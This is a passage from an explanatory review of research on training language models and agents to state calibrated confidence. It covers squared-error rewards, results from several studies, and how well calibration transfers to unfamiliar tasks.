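Larger and newer models show the clearest gains when judging existing answers or work, as the Anthropic models did with P(True) and GLM-5.2 did when choosing among finished attempts. The trend is weaker when models make predictions before doing the work. AUROC for P(IK) rose with size, but on Barkan and colleagues' short programming tasks, AUROC seemed to rise with capability only in the Claude family, not in the GPT or Llama families.

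Overconfidence and calibration error often fall too, but on a fixed set of questions they can fall just because models get more of the questions right. A model that always states about 85% confidence is 45 points overconfident when it gets 40% right, well calibrated on average when it gets 85% right, and underconfident above that. On a harder benchmark, it will be overconfident again. This may partly explain why recent models can look underconfident on one test and badly overconfident on another.

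A fairer comparison would choose questions for each model so that all the models had the same accuracy. Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment came close to this, and every model in it still overestimated its chances of success, including the newest ones, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

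## Can training improve a model's self-knowledge, and does the gain hold on unfamiliar tasks?

Training can make a language model's stated confidence much better calibrated and somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Part of this gain usually carries over to unfamiliar tasks, but the stated confidence is much less well calibrated there.

### Why squared error draws out honest percentages

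A trainer can see what confidence a model states and whether its answer is right, but not how sure the model is. The trainer therefore needs a penalty that is smallest when the model is honest. Squared error, on which the Brier score is based, works this way. Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong, so on average it is

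$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the average penalty is smallest when $q = p$. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

Many reasonable-looking penalties don't have this property. With absolute error, the average penalty is $p + (1-2p)\,q$, a straight line in $q$, so it is smallest at one end of the scale. When the true chance is 70%, honestly stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.42, but stating 100% gives only 0.30. A model trained with this penalty would learn to state 0% or 100%.

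An answer is already right or wrong once the model has written it, so the chance $p$ is the share of right answers among all those the model can't tell apart. If it can't tell any of its answers apart, it minimizes the penalty by stating its overall success rate every time, as Model B does. Squared error rewards a model for using any signal it has about which answers are right, but doesn't ensure that it has one.

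### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added this penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They had the model state its confidence after answering and subtracted the squared error:

$$\text{reward} = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is the usual reward. The average reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$, which reaches its maximum of $p^2$ when the model is honest ($q = p$). Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

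A model could become perfectly calibrated by giving wrong answers on purpose and stating 0% confidence, but its reward would be 0, which is less than the average of $p^2$ it would get for an honest answer with any chance $p$ of being right. With the logarithmic penalty, another common way to reward honest probabilities, deliberate errors can get the higher reward. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, compared with 0 for a deliberate error.

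Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of these paragraphs from some questions.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Trained on accuracy alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate model judging its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
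| Trained on accuracy and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The model trained on accuracy alone was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had always stated 100% confidence. Training with the combined reward removed nearly all of the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. It also did slightly better than using a second model trained to judge the answers, which takes twice as much computation to run.

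*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* uses an algebraically equivalent reward on other factual questions. Training reduced calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, to 35.8%. Always stating 35.8% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had learned more than its average success rate. The share of its wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%.

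The same study also trained a model to write a warning marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. Using the marker therefore raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. The share of wrong answers that came with the marker rose from 38% to 59% across six sets of questions. A warning at that stage is useful because the software around the model can still look something up before the model answers.

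### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict. Suppose a model is right on half its attempts at a problem, and usually states 95% confidence when right and 85% when wrong. The accuracy reward makes the right attempts more common. The calibration reward pushes the model's average confidence down, which makes the 95% attempts less common, and those are mostly the right ones. They prove that the two rewards conflict whenever a model is overconfident on average and more confident when right.

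But the proof is about the model's average confidence on a problem, while Damani and colleagues penalize each attempt separately. In this example, their penalty is about 0.003 for a right attempt and 0.72 for a wrong one, so it favours the right attempts too.

A combined reward can also interfere with learning in another way, because every token in an attempt shares one score. If one wrong attempt states 0% confidence and another states 90%, the first scores 0 and the second −0.81. Training then makes the reasoning in the first attempt more likely, even though it was no better.

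Ma and colleagues avoid this by using the accuracy reward to train only the model's reasoning and answer, and the confidence reward to train only its stated confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and averaged its results over five tests.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Damani and colleagues' combined reward | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Decoupled rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |
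| Ma and colleagues' method without the decoupling | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that decoupling helps, since they compare versions of the same method. The evidence that a combined reward harms accuracy is weaker. The model trained on accuracy alone scored 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence and 57.4% when it did. The model trained with the combined reward scored less than a point below 57.4%. The largest loss, from 40.0% to 32.8%, was on a contest with only 30 problems. Damani and colleagues found a loss of about one point on HotpotQA, while Wang and colleagues, who also trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, found a gain of about one point.

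Ma and colleagues' confidence reward also has a flaw in principle, because it uses the absolute error between the model's stated confidence and a target. The target mixes the attempt's result with the success rate over all attempts at the problem. Suppose the two count equally, and the model succeeds on 70% of its attempts but can't tell which. The target is then 85% for a right attempt and 35% for a wrong one, and the model minimizes its average absolute error by stating 85%. With squared error, it would do best by stating 70%, its actual success rate. The flaw matters less if the model can recognize its wrong attempts.

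### Confidence values the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that a model produces, so if a model states 95% confidence in nearly every attempt, training seldom tests what reward 30% would have received. Wang and colleagues argue that this is why models trained with calibration rewards still keep to a few high confidence values. After training with the combined reward, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

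Their remedy is a preparatory stage of training on examples:

1. Sample 50 answers to each question.
2. Give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result (1 or 0).
3. Select equal numbers of answers at each target level.
4. Train the model to state these targets, but to imitate the reasoning only when the answer is right.

Reinforcement learning then starts from a model that already uses the whole scale. Starting from this model lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86 with the combined reward. It also improved both measures for the other four reinforcement learning methods tested.

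### Confidence before and after reasoning

Before reasoning, a model can estimate how often it would solve a question. Afterwards, it can judge the particular answer it reached. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state both estimates. Training compared the first with the share of the model's attempts at the question that were right, and the second with whether this attempt was right. It used squared error for both, alongside a reward for accuracy.

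The researchers trained two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They had to train the earlier estimate by itself first, because otherwise the larger differences in the other rewards outweighed those in its own, and the estimate settled on a few values.

On new problems of the same kind, the smaller model's confidence after reasoning had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.092 when trained with Damani and colleagues' reward and 0.211 when trained on accuracy alone. For the larger model, the two versions trained on confidence had nearly equal ECEs, 0.022 and 0.029. These figures make every method look slightly better than it is, because Finlay and colleagues used the same problems to choose which saved version of each model to report.

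One comparison method asked the larger model for its confidence only before it reasoned. Its ECE was also excellent, at 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. CALIBER's AUROC was 0.80, but that score is for the later estimate, so it doesn't show how well the model can predict its success before reasoning.

Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets. On familiar problems, the swap made the smaller model's ECE slightly better (0.024) and the larger model's worse (0.087). On all three unfamiliar tests, it made ECE worse for both models, by 0.03 to 0.23. This is fairly good evidence that matching the target to what the model knows at each point helps calibration carry over to unfamiliar problems.

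### Early tests of transfer

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. To test whether this training transfers to new tasks, they trained one version only on trivia and another on trivia, arithmetic, programming and story completion, where the model guesses the last word of a passage. Neither version trained on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

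| Test | AUROC, trivia training | AUROC, broader training | Brier, trivia training | Brier, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |

After training on trivia alone, the model was even better at separating questions it could answer from those it couldn't in arithmetic than in trivia. This may reflect how easy arithmetic difficulty is to judge, since sums with longer numbers are harder, more than the model's self-knowledge. The separation was much weaker on the other three tasks. Calibration was often poor, and the predictions were mostly too low. On story completion, P(IK), the model's predicted probability that it knows the answer, was low for nearly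 every passage, and its Brier score was far worse than the 0.25 that a model gets by always predicting 50%.

Broader training fixed most of this, but it also made three of the four new tasks familiar, so only the word problems still tested transfer. On those, the model got better at ranking problems by how likely it was to solve them, with AUROC rising from 0.624 to 0.752. Calibration also improved, but the model went from mostly underestimating its chances to overestimating them.

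Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. The target confidence for each question was GPT-3's success rate on that type of question. They then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208?" GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% across the question types used in training and 65% across those with several right answers, so the model had to state much higher confidence on the latter to be calibrated.

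The table gives Brier scores. The constant is the single confidence that worked best on the training questions.

| Measure of confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of "True", trained | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Token probability of the answer, untrained | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence clearly beat the constant baseline on questions with several answers, although it was still too low. On multiplication and division it only matched the baseline, and the model's untrained token probabilities did better. The training targets may partly explain the weaker arithmetic result. GPT-3 learned from them how hard each type of question was, so it could have low confidence in "10 × 10 = 100" because it usually fails at two-digit multiplication.

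### What carries over from newer training

Three of the newer studies tested their models on unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA and tested on six other sets, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science. Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on eight sets of general questions. Finlay and colleagues also trained on mathematics, but tested on three sets of factual and science questions. The table shows each study's average result across its unfamiliar sets.

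| Training | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar, before training | ECE, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar, before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, 7B | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Wang and colleagues, 8B, combined reward | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| The same, with the preparatory stage | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
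| Finlay and colleagues, 7B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.48 |

Calibration error was two to eight times as high on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones, but still much lower than before training. Damani and colleagues' model and the larger Cohere model kept at least four-fifths of their AUROC gain on unfamiliar questions, while the others kept between a quarter and two-fifths.

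The drop in ECE is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because every model was badly overconfident on these questions before training, and anything that lowered its confidence would have reduced ECE. The smaller Cohere model's ECE on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 0.419 to 0.093, but its AUROC only rose from 0.584 to 0.585, so it had learned to state lower confidence without getting better at recognizing its errors. Wang and colleagues' preparatory stage alone nearly halved ECE on the general questions but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

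On other questions, self-knowledge did improve. After training only on mathematics, the larger Cohere model's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.60 to 0.86. Its Brier score was 0.170, much better than the 0.245 it would have got by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

Separate judges of a model's answers generalized less well to unfamiliar tasks. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to judge HotpotQA answers, and on the six unfamiliar sets it had an AUROC of 0.58 and an ECE of 0.24. A probe on the answering model's activations had an AUROC of 0.55 on HotpotQA, barely better than chance, and 0.53 on the unfamiliar sets. Damani and colleagues suggest that their own method generalized better because the model reasons about its uncertainty and uses the same internal information to answer and to judge, but they didn't test these explanations separately.

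### Training agents to foresee failure

An agent's confidence that a run will succeed can be scored only after the run ends. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The agent attempted each task six times and stated at every step the probability that the run would succeed. The main reward used the squared error between each stated probability and the run's outcome.

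Across four versions of the training, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Most of the drop in error came from learning that success is rare. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. An agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.054 (lower is better), and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

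Discrimination also improved somewhat. Over the first three steps of each run, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The change was clearest at the first step, where AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. With the randomness removed from its output, the untrained agent had stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks checked.

The agent had learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but not which of its attempts at the same task would fail. When attempts at the same task were compared, AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, which was not a significant change. Only about 15 to 20 tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so the test could have missed a small gain. The training also teaches the agent more about differences between tasks than between attempts. When all six attempts at a task fail, training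 on every step lowers the agent's confidence in that task. Only tasks with mixed results can teach it how a failing attempt differs from a successful one at the same task.

A second experiment, in the text-adventure environment TextWorld, did find a small improvement in telling attempts apart early in a run. But the agent had first trained in TextWorld, so the result shows that the method works there too and doesn't test whether confidence learned in one setting transfers to another.

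### Transfer across agent tasks

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) tested transfer between agent tasks. They fitted a simple formula to estimate an agent's chance of success, without training the agent itself. The formula uses 48 statistics from the agent's token probabilities over a whole run, such as how confidence changed from step to step.

The formula's ordering of runs transferred to another benchmark, but its calibration did not. When Zhang and colleagues fitted it to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, AUROC was 0.645, the same as for a formula fitted to Humanity's Last Exam itself (0.644). But ECE was 0.504 instead of 0.031, because far fewer runs succeeded than the formula predicted.

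The most demanding test was GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve planning and using tools. Zhang and colleagues fitted a general formula to seven pooled sets of questions, then compared it with one fitted to GAIA.

| Fitted to | ECE on GAIA | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions only | 0.255 | 0.273 | 0.620 |
| Seven other sets | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |
| GAIA itself | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

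Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the general formula had the best ECE, but the formula fitted to GAIA was better on the other two measures. A Brier score of 0.245 is barely better than the 0.25 that results from always stating 50%. Variety in the training data helped calibration here, as it had for the word problems in 2022, but the estimates that carried over contained little information about individual runs.

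A model's ranking of its answers by confidence generally transfers to unfamiliar tasks better than its confidence percentages do, though not always well. To be accurate, the percentages must match how often the model succeeds at the new task, and the model can't learn that rate from training on other tasks.

### How unfamiliar were the tasks?

Most of these tests used the same form of question on a new subject. Damani and colleagues trained their model on short factual questions and tested it on other short questions, each with one answer that a program could check. Lin and colleagues trained on one kind of arithmetic and tested on another. The change from trivia to programming in 2022 was larger, and discrimination dropped sharply.

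Similarity of subject doesn't reliably predict what will carry over. Zhang and colleagues' formula did well when they moved it from MMLU-Pro to StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, with an ECE of 0.028. It did badly on Humanity's Last Exam, although its statistics on that test looked more like those on MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the formula worked on StrategyQA because the answer format is similar to MMLU-Pro's. Transfer could also depend on the tests having similar success rates, which would explain both the good result on StrategyQA and the bad one on Humanity's Last Exam.

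None of these studies trained a model's stated confidence on short questions and then tested it on long agent tasks, such as software repairs that take hours. The models trained with confidence rewards had at most 30 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the same training would help the strongest models, some of which already use the whole confidence scale.
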